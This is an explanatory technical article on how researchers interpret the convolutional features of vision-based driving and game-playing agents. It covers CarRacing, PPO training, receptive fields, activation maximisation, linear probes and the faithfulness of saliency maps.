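# Interpreting the convolutional features of vision-based driving agents

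## How does a driving agent turn camera pixels into steering?

A vision-based driving agent is a program that converts images of the road into steering and pedal commands. In an end-to-end agent, a single neural network does this, with no separate module to find the lane or plan a path. The first layers are usually convolutional, which means they scan the image for small patterns and output a map of where each one occurs. Engineers choose the number and size of these layers, but training sets their weights and so determines which patterns they detect. Research on interpreting these agents tries to identify those patterns and use them to explain why an agent that drives well on familiar images leaves the road when the images look different.

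### The task and the learning loop

CarRacing, a small simulated task in the Gymnasium software library, is a convenient example because it shows all the parts together. Gymnasium's *Car Racing* page describes the input as a 96-by-96-pixel colour image of the car and nearby track, seen from directly above. A strip of indicators along the bottom shows speed, wheel sensors, steering position and rotation. Each episode starts with the car at rest in the middle of the road on a new random track. For each frame, the agent outputs three numbers: steering from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), gas from 0 to 1, and brake from 0 to 1.

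The agent loses 0.1 points every frame. The track consists of N tiles, and the first visit to each one earns 1000/N points, so a complete lap in 732 frames scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. If the agent drives far off the track, it loses 100 points and the episode ends. Otherwise, the episode stops after 1,000 frames. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, count the task as solved when an agent averages more than 900. A car that visits every tile but reaches the last one on the final permitted frame scores exactly 900, so an agent can miss few tiles and still pass.

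Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward of this kind. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on the subject, describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward and the next observation. Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode, though many versions give later rewards slightly less weight. An observation can be incomplete. For example, a single CarRacing frame doesn't show the track beyond its border, and it shows the car's speed only in the indicator strip.

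The policy maps an observation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The value function is the agent's estimate of the future return from the current observation if it keeps following the same policy. In CarRacing, a good estimate drops when the car approaches a bend too fast, some frames before the car misses any tile.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the training method behind many of these agents, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It alternates between driving with the current policy to gather a batch of frames and making several passes over that batch to improve the policy. Let r be the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that gathered the data. Let A be the action's advantage, an estimate of how much better it was than the policy's average choice in that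 situation. PPO maximises the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds r between the two limits. Schulman and colleagues got their best results on simulated robot tasks with ε = 0.2. At that setting a successful action becomes more probable, but the objective stops paying for the change once the probability has risen by a fifth. Without some such limit, repeated passes over the same data can wreck the policy.

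### From pixels to feature maps

A convolutional layer applies small grids of weights called filters, or kernels, to an image. As *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) explains, the layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds the products to get a single number. It then slides the filter to the next patch and repeats the calculation with the same weights. A colour image has red, green and blue values for every pixel, so an 8 × 8 filter has 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 weights.

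Suppose someone wrote such a filter by hand, with positive weights on the green values in its left half and equal negative weights in its right half. The halves cancel over plain grass, but the sum is large where grass lies on the left and grey road on the right. Sliding the filter over the frame gives a grid of numbers that are high along the left edge of the road and close to zero over grass and tarmac. The sum is negative along the right edge, but the network replaces negative numbers with zero after each convolution. The resulting grid is a feature map, and the filter that produces it is a channel. A trained layer has dozens of channels, and the next layer's filters run over all their maps together, so later channels respond to arrangements of earlier patterns.

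The stride is the number of steps the filter moves between positions. For an unpadded input of side i, a filter of side k and a stride of s, Dumoulin and Visin give the side of the feature map as (i − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1.

A standard encoder makes this concrete. Stable-Baselines3's *Policy Networks* page, part of the manual of a reinforcement learning library, names the "Nature CNN" as the default for images; the name recalls the journal that published an Atari-playing network in 2015. The code in rlightning, another library, spells out its three convolutional layers. Fed with a CarRacing frame, they produce the following:

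| Layer | Filter side | Stride | Channels | Positions per side | Values in all | Receptive field (pixels per side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 23 | 16,928 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 64 | 10 | 6,400 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 64 | 8 | 4,096 | 36 |

In the second layer, (23 − 4)/2 is 9.5, which rounds down to 9, so the layer skips the last row and column of the first layer's maps. The lowest four rows and rightmost four columns of the image therefore can't affect this network's driving. In CarRacing, those rows are part of the indicator strip.

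The receptive field in the last column is the patch of the input image that can affect one value in a feature map. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula in which each layer adds its filter side minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it. The first layer covers 8 pixels, the second 8 + 3 × 4 = 20, and the third 20 + 2 × 4 × 2 = 36. This limits what a channel can respond to. A first-layer channel can pick up an edge or a patch of colour. A third-layer channel covers a little over a third of the frame's width, which is enough for a stretch of road with both its edges, but no convolutional channel in this network covers the whole scene.

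*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that pixels' influence on a unit follows a roughly bell-shaped curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. So 36 pixels is an upper bound on the size of the patch that matters in practice, and a heat map that highlights the full square around an active unit overstates the area the unit responded to.

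### From feature maps to steering

After the third layer, the network flattens its 8 × 8 × 64 maps into one list of 4,096 numbers. A fully connected layer, in which each output has a separate weight for every number in the list, then condenses the list. In rlightning's version, this layer has 256 outputs. For PPO, Stable-Baselines3 then adds only one linear layer to produce the action and another to produce the value estimate. Both use the same encoder by default.

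The three convolutional layers have about 76,000 weights in total, while the fully connected layer after them has more than a million. A convolutional channel uses the same weights at every position, but after flattening, the fully connected layer has separate weights for each of the channel's 64 positions. A road edge near the top of the frame may therefore push the steering left while the same edge lower down pushes it right. Knowing what a channel responds to isn't enough to determine how it affects the car.

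(Agents that nominally share an architecture can differ here too. araffin (2021), in *CNN Architecture*, a bug report on one codebase, pointed out that its last convolutional layer had 32 channels where the Nature CNN has 64.)

For each continuous control, such as steering, the agent usually outputs a bell curve over possible values. The network computes the mean, and a separate learned number sets the spread. During training, the agent picks its steering at random from this curve, so it tries different actions. During testing, researchers often use only the mean.

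### What reward puts into the features, and what imitation puts there

When the policy and the value function share an encoder, Schulman and colleagues train both with one objective, which is the clipped term above, minus a multiple of the squared error of the value estimate, plus a small bonus for varied actions. Every change to the filters during training comes from these terms, and none of them measures how well the features match the image. Tang and colleagues draw the same point from earlier research, that an agent's representation doesn't need enough information to reconstruct the full image as long as it predicts the quantities that matter for planning.

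Training thus doesn't need to produce features for anything in the image that doesn't help the return, though harmless features left over from the random starting weights may survive. When several cues work equally well, the reward doesn't favour the one a human would call the road. Because the grass and the track keep their colours across episodes in CarRacing's default version, a policy that steers away from green could earn as much as one that follows the shape of the track. Such a cue is called a shortcut. It works in training because it happens to occur alongside what matters, and it fails when the two no longer occur together.

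An agent trained on reward can also learn to use information that nobody gave it directly. In *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments*, Bári and Palkovics (2025) trained a convolutional network with PPO to drive one car on one track in the TORCS racing simulator, from pixels alone. The main reward was for progress along the centreline at each step. The agent needed about 10 million steps to complete its first full lap, and it spent around 4 million of those learning to brake for a single hairpin. After about a billion steps, it drove at what the researchers judge to be a professional human level. By then it eased off the brake as the wheels began to lock, although it had no wheel-speed sensor. Bári and Palkovics suggest that the agent recognises the loss of steering that comes with locked wheels. This is plausible, but they infer it from the driving, and identifying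 which features carry the information, if any do, would require examining the network itself.

Imitation learning trains the same sort of network on a different signal. Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, recorded a person driving a miniature car by remote control around a printed road mat, some 18,500 usable frames in all. They then trained a convolutional network to reproduce the driver's commands from the camera image and an instruction such as "turn left". For a recorded steering angle δ and speed v, and the network's outputs δ̂ and v̂, the loss is the average over frames of

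w_δ(δ − δ̂)² + w_v(v − v̂)²

with a weight of 1 on steering and at most 0.25 on speed. Their compact network followed its routes with a mean error of 6.1 cm, against 4.7 cm for the human laps, though it failed on the loop with the left turn.

This loss favours any feature that predicts the driver's commands, whether or not it helps with driving. For example, people turn the wheel smoothly, so in recorded CarRacing laps the steering indicator at the bottom of the frame is a good guide to the next command. A network trained to imitate those laps could lower its loss by copying the indicator, but when driving alone it would mostly repeat its own previous commands. Reinforcement learning rewards this copying only if it gets the car round the bend. When Couto and colleagues trained a larger network, they chose which version to keep by letting each candidate drive in simulation, because the lowest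 error on held-out recordings did not identify the best driver.

### When the inputs change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs an agent sees in training and those it meets later. The world may look different, as in versions of CarRacing with altered colours or backgrounds, or the agent may meet new situations. An agent trained by imitation is especially vulnerable to new situations because its training frames come from a competent driver's laps, so one small steering error can carry the car to a position from which it has no examples. Couto and colleagues added simulated recoveries from off-route positions to their larger network's training data. An agent trained by reinforcement learning collects its own frames, including those from its mistakes, so it has usually seen plenty of grass, but only in the simulator's colours.

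The visual style of the images alone can substantially affect how well a policy steers. Couto and colleagues ran a policy trained on real camera images in a simulated copy of the same track, where it strayed 28.0 cm from the route on average. The error fell to 13.1 cm when a second network first translated the simulated frames into the style of the real camera.

Explaining a failure of this sort requires separating three questions: what a feature responds to, whether the action depends on it, and whether it causes the failure. For example, running many frames through the network can show that a third-layer channel's values rise whenever a left bend comes into view. It can't show that the steering depends on the channel, because the encoder also feeds the value estimate, and the channel may affect only that. Testing for this dependence requires changing the channel's values and checking whether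 the steering changes.

Suppose the grass changes colour, the channel stops responding, and the car drives straight on at a left bend. Even if steering depends on that channel on ordinary frames, the failure may have another cause, such as a different channel that has started responding to the whole background. Testing whether the first channel is responsible requires restoring its normal values during the failing run and checking whether the car makes the turn.

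## How do you find out what a convolutional channel responds to?

The simplest way to find out what a channel responds to is to draw its weights, but this works only in the first layer. A first-layer filter has one weight for each colour of each pixel it covers, so its weights form a small picture. The first layer of the CarRacing network would give 32 coloured tiles, each 8 pixels wide. The grass-and-road filter described earlier would be easy to recognise by its two contrasting halves.

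*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) plots the first-layer weights of agents in the Atari Zoo, a collection that covers 55 Atari video games. The agents come from seven training algorithms, but all have three convolutional layers with the same filter sizes as the Nature CNN, and all take the four latest greyscale frames as input. The gradient-based algorithms, which include the usual forms of reinforcement learning, sometimes produced filters that resembled edge detectors, though less crisp than those in networks trained on photographs. These algorithms also produced larger weights for the current frame than for the three older ones. When they failed to learn a game, the filters looked more random.

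However, agents can play well without tidy filters. Two of the seven algorithms were evolutionary: they try random changes to the weights and favour those that lead to high scores. Their filters looked irregular even in games where they were competitive with the other algorithms.

From the second layer on, the weights multiply the outputs of other channels instead of colours. A second-layer filter in the CarRacing network has 4 × 4 × 32 = 512 weights, and a drawing of them means little unless you already know what the 32 first-layer channels respond to.

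### Recording the channel on real frames

For deeper layers, researchers run recorded frames through the network and display each feature map next to the frame that produced it. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this for a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained by reinforcement learning to move a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. The first layer's maps were active at walls, paths and corners. None was distinctly active at the mouse or the cheese, although each maze contains only one of each.

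The layer did represent both the mouse and the cheese, though no single channel's map showed this. Trim and Grayston described each position by its values in all 64 channels and grouped positions with similar values. The mouse and cheese positions fell outside the clusters formed by the rest of the maze, and the researchers identified each object by comparing these positions with the input image. This was a small study of one network, and the method gave much less readable results about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels, each with a 16 × 16 map.

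Browsing maps is slow, since even the small CarRacing network has 160 channels, but a program can search for each channel's top-activating frames automatically. For each of several thousand recorded frames, it finds the highest value in the channel's map and notes its position. It then sorts the frames by this value and crops the receptive field at the noted position from each of the top frames. In the CarRacing network, neighbouring third-layer positions are 8 pixels apart, so a peak in row r (counting from zero) corresponds to pixel rows 8r to 8r + 35. For example, a peak in row 2 and column 5 gives a patch covering pixel rows 16 to 51 and columns 40 to 75.

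Such and colleagues used both methods on agents playing Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine and must surface for oxygen. In animated feature maps, they noticed a third-layer channel whose bright spot followed the submarine. The channel's top-activating patches showed submarines, which confirmed the observation. In another agent, one first-layer channel always peaked at the same place on the screen, which may give later layers a fixed reference point. A second channel responded to blinking objects. The submarine and the oxygen gauge both blink when air is running out, and the network can detect this because it receives four frames at a time.

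These patches can still be ambiguous. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where either the bird or the branch could be responsible. Similarly, if a CarRacing channel's top frames all show left bends, it may respond to the curve of the road or to the patch of green inside the bend. The two always occur together in the game, so more frames from it won't help. Telling them apart requires frames edited to change the colour of the grass but keep the shape of the road.

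Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the usual practice of viewing the nine images that activate a unit most strongly may reveal only one of several patterns it responds to. The top frames also don't show what causes moderate activations, which may steer the car most of the time. Sampling frames from the whole range of activations takes little effort and helps with both problems.

### Building an image that activates the channel

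Activation maximisation dispenses with recorded frames. It searches for an artificial image that makes the channel respond as strongly as possible. Let a(x) be the channel's activation at a chosen position when the input image is x, and let R(x) be a penalty on unnatural-looking images. The objective is

x* = arg max over x of [ a(x) − R(x) ]

The search usually starts from random noise and repeats the update

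x_(t+1) = x_t + ε₁ ∂a/∂x_t − ε₂ ∂R/∂x_t

The gradient ∂a/∂x_t measures how much a small increase in each colour value of each pixel would raise the activation. The constants ε₁ and ε₂ set the step sizes. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Researchers call the result a feature visualisation.

Activation maximisation shows little about a first-layer channel that a drawing of its weights doesn't. The channel's activation, before negative values are set to zero, is a weighted sum of pixels, so its gradient is the filter itself and each step adds a faint copy of the filter's weights to the image. In deeper layers the gradient depends on the image, and a search without penalties usually ends in fine-grained noise. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image, which an image classifier labels "bell pepper" although it doesn't look like anything.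 Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, attribute the noise to gradients that often have large components in very fine detail, which networks are sensitive to but natural images contain little of.

A common remedy penalises total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, to favour smooth images. Another shifts the image randomly by a few pixels before each optimisation step, so only patterns that survive the shift build up. Zhu and Cangelosi represent the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and optimise the waves instead of the pixels. On MobileNet, a convolutional image classifier, the images for early channels showed edges and fine textures, those for middle channels showed honeycombs and grids, and those for late channels showed patterns resembling fur and eyes. Unlike recorded frames, a synthetic image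 can also isolate a pattern from whatever usually accompanies it.

### Where activation maximisation fails: the CoinRun agent

Hilton and colleagues (2020) tried most of these methods on one agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, avoids enemies and buzzsaws, and collects a coin at the far end. The agent's only input is a 64-by-64-pixel colour frame. Two small squares painted in the top left corner of the frame show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed as shades of grey. They trained the network with PPO for about 2 billion steps, with a fixed reward for reaching the coin, so the value function estimates the chance of finishing the level, slightly reduced for the time it will take.

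The encoder has five convolutional layers. Pooling steps after the first, third, fourth and fifth layers combine each 2 × 2 block of values into one. Treating each pooling step as a filter of side 2 and stride 2, the receptive-field formula given earlier yields the last column:

| Layer | Filter side | Channels | Receptive field (pixels per side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 16 |
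| 3 | 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 32 | 42 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 78 (more than the frame) |

Three fully connected layers follow, and the last of them outputs the value estimate and nine numbers that set the action probabilities.

Hilton and colleagues found the third layer much easier to read than the others. It contained detectors for coins, buzzsaws, enemies and the ends of platforms. The first layers seemed to hold memorised colour configurations, and the later ones mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher. The researchers noticed that the game rearranges its objects from level to level but hardly varies its colours and rules, and they suggested that features become readable where training is varied. They had also made the network easier to read by cutting the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5, which concentrated the object detectors in one layer instead of spreading them over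 several.

Activation maximisation failed even on this readable layer. It produced only featureless clouds of colour, although the same method gives detailed images for a classifier trained on photographs. Only the first layers of the two networks gave comparable results. Hilton and colleagues tried several changes to the method and to the agent's training, but none noticeably improved the images. They tried larger and smaller random shifts, and other objectives, including one that exaggerates whatever the layer computes for a given frame. They also penalised extreme colours, which only shrank the brightly coloured region. They retrained the agent on randomly generated artwork and on noisy images, and briefly tried adversarial training (training on images altered to mislead the network).

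Their explanation is that CoinRun takes little visual ability. A few pixels in the right arrangement can distinguish a coin from a buzzsaw, and a detector for those pixels is a shortcut that works as long as the frames come from the game. Activation maximisation searches all possible images, and such a detector behaves unpredictably outside the game's frames. This explanation fits what they saw, but they didn't test it directly, and randomly generated artwork didn't help, which suggests that visual variety alone isn't enough. If the explanation is right, CarRacing agents should have the same problem, since a few green and grey pixels are enough to find the road.

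### Grouping channels and mapping them by position

Top-activating frames worked where synthesis had failed, because they keep the search inside the game. Hilton and colleagues first grouped the channels by non-negative matrix factorisation. They sampled a few thousand frames and built a matrix A with one row for every position in every frame and one column for every channel. Each entry is the activation of that channel at that position. For 2,000 frames and a layer with 32 × 32 positions and 32 channels, A has about 2 million rows and 32 columns. The method then looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

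A ≈ WH

For k groups, H has k rows, each giving the channels' weights in one group. W has one row for every row of A, giving the strength of each group at that position. Because W and H contain no negative numbers, groups can add up but never cancel. This constraint suits activations, which the network already keeps at zero or above.

With 16 groups, the strongest patches for most groups showed something recognisable, such as coins, buzzsaws or the left edges of boxes. Most groups were largely one channel, so the method mainly picked out the channels worth viewing. Hilton and colleagues got more useful groups by factorising a different matrix, made up of each channel's estimated contributions to the value function. This favours channels that matter to the agent over channels that are merely active. Contributions can be negative, so they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.

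The rows of A do not record where in the frame they came from. This loses information in CoinRun, because the agent is always in the centre and the speed squares are always in the top left corner. Hilton and colleagues therefore repeated the search separately for each position in the layer. They found the frame that activated the group most strongly at that position and placed the patch from that frame at the corresponding point of a composite image.

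The composite for the coin group was mostly blank in the left half of the frame, where coins never appear, but it showed white speed squares in the top left corner. The feature that detected coins also responded strongly when the horizontal speed square was white, which means the agent was running right at full speed. In the ordinary ranking, this feature had looked like only a coin detector. A driving agent could easily have similar features, because CarRacing also keeps its instruments in one place.

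### Why the pictures are clearer for some agents

Other researchers did sometimes get readable synthetic images from agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such and colleagues ran activation maximisation on Atari agents trained with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and Rainbow, a later variant. In Seaquest, the image for one Rainbow output contained what looked like the submarine and the seabed, but the images for the DQN outputs weren't readable. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, one Rainbow unit in the fully connected layer seemed to capture the traffic lanes. For third-layer channels in Seaquest, the researchers tuned the penalties by hand to improve the images, but some images still made no sense until they looked at the patches that activated the channels most.

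*Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (Luo, Green and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a convolutional network that flies a simulated drone towards cubes. Each image was generated to maximise the probability of one action, which is a simpler target than a hidden channel. For a policy that collected almost every cube, the image for "left" showed something blocking the left of the view, and the images for "forward" and "right" followed the same pattern. For a barely trained policy, all three images were noise. A third policy had learned never to turn left, and only its image for "right" made sense.

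The drone images agree with what Luo and colleagues already knew about each policy, so they are a useful check on the method. But a noisy image doesn't show that a network has learned nothing, because a highly skilled CoinRun agent produced images that were just as unreadable.

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the usual penalties also failed on their Atari agents, and stopped searching over pixels directly. They trained a second network on 10,000 frames from the agent's own play to generate game images from 100 numbers, then searched over those numbers for images that would produce a chosen output. Whichever of a Seaquest agent's actions they maximised, many of the images showed a nearly empty oxygen gauge, even though moving up is the only sensible action when oxygen is that low. They concluded that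 the agent hadn't learned to surface for air, and when they watched it play, suffocation was its main cause of death.

These images can't show details that the generator can't reproduce. To check for missing details, the agents played while seeing only the generator's copies of the frames. The average score stayed at 14 in Pong but fell from 64 to 31 in Q*bert, because the Q*bert copies had lost something that agent relied on.

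### Can a clear picture still mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a feature visualisation can be unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, a convolutional image classifier, that passes on one signal for photographs and another for the synthetic images produced during activation maximisation. Their detector distinguished the two kinds of image with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit can make a unit that responds to feathers in photographs produce a visualisation of a doughnut. When they scrambled the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

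Nobody is likely to rig a driving agent like this, so their test on an unaltered Inception-V1 is more relevant. They generated an image for each class, such as "cat", fed it back into the network, and compared its activations in each layer with those from photographs of that class. A score of 1 means the activations are as similar as those from two photographs of the same class, and 0 means they are no more similar than those from photographs of different classes. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, then rose. So the generated images activate the class output mostly by a different path through the network than photographs do.

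This test covered only output units and one way of making the images. A third-layer channel in a driving agent has just two layers beneath it, so there are fewer ways for a synthetic image and a driving frame to activate it through different patterns in the earlier layers. The same comparison is still easy to run by synthesising an image for the channel and checking whether it activates the earlier layers in the same way as the channel's top-activating frames.

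Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any method that searches for the images that maximise a unit's output. Suppose the output ranges from f_min to f_max, and we know exactly which images produce these two extremes. Guessing the midpoint for every other image then gives an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For example, two channels may both respond most strongly to the same image of a sharp left bend, while one also responds to every gentle bend and the other responds to nothing else. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so the images may still be informative about many trained channels. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images, always alongside real examples, to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

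Later methods try to make synthetic images produce activations closer to those of real images. One of them, Prototype Generation by Tagade and Rumbelow, appeared in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), a contest to find trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in an image classifier. They found that maximising a class output tended to hide subtle features such as trojans behind stronger natural ones, so they changed the objective, but they still expected the method to be hard to use for finding trojans at scale. *VITAL* (2025) matches the distribution of activations from real images, and reports that people in two user studies found its images easier to interpret than those from earlier methods. An image that is easy to interpret may still misrepresent what the channel responds to. Both methods were also developed for image classifiers, where natural photographs supply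 far more visual variety than a simulated race track.

### Testing for a known quantity with a linear probe

The methods so far start from a channel and look for its meaning. A linear probe works the other way round and tests whether a chosen quantity, such as the car's speed or its distance from the centre of the road, can be read from the features. The simulator supplies the true value y_i for each recorded frame i. If h_i is the list of activations for that frame, the probe predicts w·h_i + b, with w and b chosen to minimise

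Σ (y_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe trained on a few thousand frames could fit them perfectly by chance, because the CarRacing network has 4,096 third-layer values per frame. The test frames should come from different tracks than the training frames, because neighbouring frames of one lap are nearly identical, and splitting them between training and testing would make almost any probe look accurate.

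A linear probe is useful because the network's next layer also starts by taking weighted sums, so it could extract anything that the probe can. A more powerful probe might itself compute the quantity from information that the agent never combines. Even a linear probe's results need to be compared with those of the same probe on the raw pixels and on an untrained copy of the encoder. For instance, CarRacing displays speed in its indicator strip, so a probe may be able to read speed even if training the encoder contributed nothing.

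A probe for wheel lock could test Bári and Palkovics's suggestion that their racing agent recognises when its wheels lock. If the probe beat both comparisons on new laps, the encoder would contain this information in an accessible form, but that wouldn't show that the agent's braking depends on it. A failed probe would also be inconclusive, because the network may store the information in a non-linear form.

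### Channels that respond to several unrelated things

Researchers call a channel polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated patterns. Some combinations are closer to a broad category than to a true mixture. For example, Nguyen and colleagues describe a unit that responds to both human and lion faces. A channel that responded to both coins and running speed would be a true mixture, because the two are unrelated. Four of the 16 labels that Hilton and colleagues gave their CoinRun groups joined two things with "or", including "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

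The position-by-position result suggests one reason why a channel can respond to both coins and speed squares after training. Coins never appear where the speed squares are, so later layers can distinguish the two by the position of a strong activation alone. The fully connected layer of a driving network has separate weights for each position, so it could likewise use one channel for both the road edge in the middle of the frame and the steering indicator at the bottom. Sharing a channel doesn't hurt the agent's performance as long as the two patterns stay in their usual places.

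A channel that responds to two different patterns is hard to interpret. If one pattern activates the channel more strongly, it can fill all the top-activating frames and hide the other. Zeroing the channel removes its response to both patterns, so a change in steering wouldn't show which one mattered. The maze network had the opposite problem, because the mouse and the cheese were visible only in combinations of channels.

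Factorisation can handle some of this, because its groups can span several channels. But the 16 CoinRun groups can't separate more than 16 patterns, and a grouping that ignores position can't separate coins from speed when both activate the same channels. Sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as combinations of a few features from a much larger learned set, remove the limit on the number of patterns. But if a coin and a white speed square produce the same activations in every channel, no method that examines one position at a time can tell them apart without information about where in the frame that position is.

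## Which parts of the picture does the action depend on, and can saliency maps be trusted to say?

Knowing what a channel responds to does not show whether the steering depends on it. A saliency map relates the image directly to the output. It is a heat map, usually laid over the frame in colour, that scores each region by its influence on one output of the network, such as the steering or the value estimate. Concluding that the agent steers by the left kerb because the map highlights it requires the map to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes. A map can look sensible without being faithful. Most of the careful tests of faithfulness date from 2018 to 2022 and used image classifiers or Atari agents, nearly all of them convolutional.

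### Maps from gradients

Let S(x) be the output to explain, here the steering, for an image x. The simplest map is the gradient

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

which is the gradient that activation maximisation follows, taken for the steering instead of a channel. If the green value of some pixel has a gradient of 0.002, raising it by one unit moves the steering by about 0.002 to the right. A single backward pass through the network, the calculation that training also uses, gives the gradients for all pixels at once. But they describe only tiny changes. Suppose the network squashes its steering output to lie between −1 and +1, and a hairpin has pushed it to 0.999. No small change to any pixel will move it much, so the map is nearly dark, even though the hairpin is the reason for the steering.

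Integrated gradients deals with this problem, known as saturation, by fading the frame in from a reference image x̄, which is usually plain black. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula as

E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes from the reference to the real frame. To score a pixel, the method averages the pixel's gradient over these images and multiplies it by the pixel's difference from the reference. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄), so if the agent steers at 0.30 on the frame and 0.10 on a black reference, they total 0.20. With a black reference, a pixel that is black in the frame always scores zero because it doesn't differ from the reference, so the method can't show that an agent relies on a black tyre mark.

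Plain gradient maps tend to be noisy, and some variants try to clean them up. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several copies of the frame, each with random noise added. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass so that each layer that replaces negative numbers with zero on the way forward also discards negative gradients on the way back, which gives much crisper pictures.

Grad-CAM works on feature maps instead of pixels. Let A^k_ij be the value of channel k at position (i, j), and Z the number of positions. Then

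α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij

map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

The weight α_k measures how much a small increase in the channel's values would raise the output, averaged over positions. The map is the sum of all the feature maps, multiplied by these weights, with negative values set to zero. For the third layer of the CarRacing network, this gives an 8 × 8 grid, which the software stretches over the 96-pixel frame.

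The formula works poorly for driving networks because they can treat the same pattern differently at different positions. When a road edge pushes the steering left in one place and right in another, averaging can cancel the gradients, giving an important channel a weight near zero. Because negative steering means left, the positive part of the map shows only what pushes the car to the right. Showing what pushes it left requires a second map, computed for −S.

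In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) made Grad-CAM maps for each action of a simulated robot arm and found that it was not always clear how to read them. One possible reason they give is the mixing of positive and negative contributions.

### Maps from blurring

The alternative is to hide part of the frame and measure how much the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, do this with a local blur. To score the location (i, j) in a frame I, they build the altered frame

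I′ = I·(1 − M) + A·M

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades out over about ten pixels. The altered frame is thus blurred around (i, j) and normal elsewhere. The score is half the squared change in the policy output:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

In this formula, π(I) is the list of numbers the network produces for the actions before converting them to probabilities. The double bars mean squaring the change in each number and adding the squares. Replacing π with the value estimate gives a second map for the value function. Greydanus and colleagues blur at every fifth pixel, so one map of an 80 × 80 frame takes 256 extra runs of the network. The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works for any architecture.

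As an example, take a car with a forward-facing camera whose only output is steering, currently 0.30. Blurring the left kerb moves the steering to 0.05, and blurring the sky moves it to 0.28. The scores are

kerb: ½ (0.30 − 0.05)² = 0.03125

sky: ½ (0.30 − 0.28)² = 0.0002

The kerb changes the steering 12.5 times as much as the sky does, but its score is about 156 times as high because the score squares the change. On a map scaled to its brightest point, the sky looks black. Squaring also removes the direction of the change, so a blur that moved the steering to 0.55 would get the same score as the kerb. If π included gas and brake, their changes would be added to the score, and a bright patch might have nothing to do with steering. Making a separate map for each control avoids this.

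Blurring one patch at a time can also miss things that matter. Suppose the agent can work out its position on the road from either kerb. Blurring either one leaves the steering at 0.30, because the other is still visible. Both kerbs therefore stay dark on the saliency map, although blurring them together would send the car off the road.

### What should replace the hidden patch?

Hiding a patch of the image means replacing it with something else, and the agent may respond to the replacement. The simplest method slides a grey square over the image. Greydanus and colleagues avoided this because the square adds its own colour and edges. In their example, the square makes a classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant. On a driving frame, a grey square on the grass could look like tarmac.

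Blurring adds less to the image, but it can't test plain areas because it leaves an evenly coloured patch unchanged. The middle of a green field scores zero even if the agent depends entirely on its colour. A blur map would highlight the boundary between grass and road both for an agent using the CarRacing shortcut described earlier, steering away from green, and for one that follows the shape of the track.

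Dai and colleagues found that blur can mislead an agent too. They used PPO to train agents to control two simulated robot arms, some with domain randomisation (randomly varying colours, textures, lighting or physics during training). Some agents mistook the blurred patch for their target, so the saliency map showed a strong influence at a place that held nothing of interest before the blur.

Dai and colleagues therefore averaged the frames from a large set of trajectories and copied the replacement patch from this average frame, which roughly represents what the agent would typically see there. They also used the average frame as the reference for integrated gradients, where it gave fewer artefacts than a black one. Their score is the size of the change, without squaring or halving it, so the kerb and sky in the example above would score 0.25 and 0.02.

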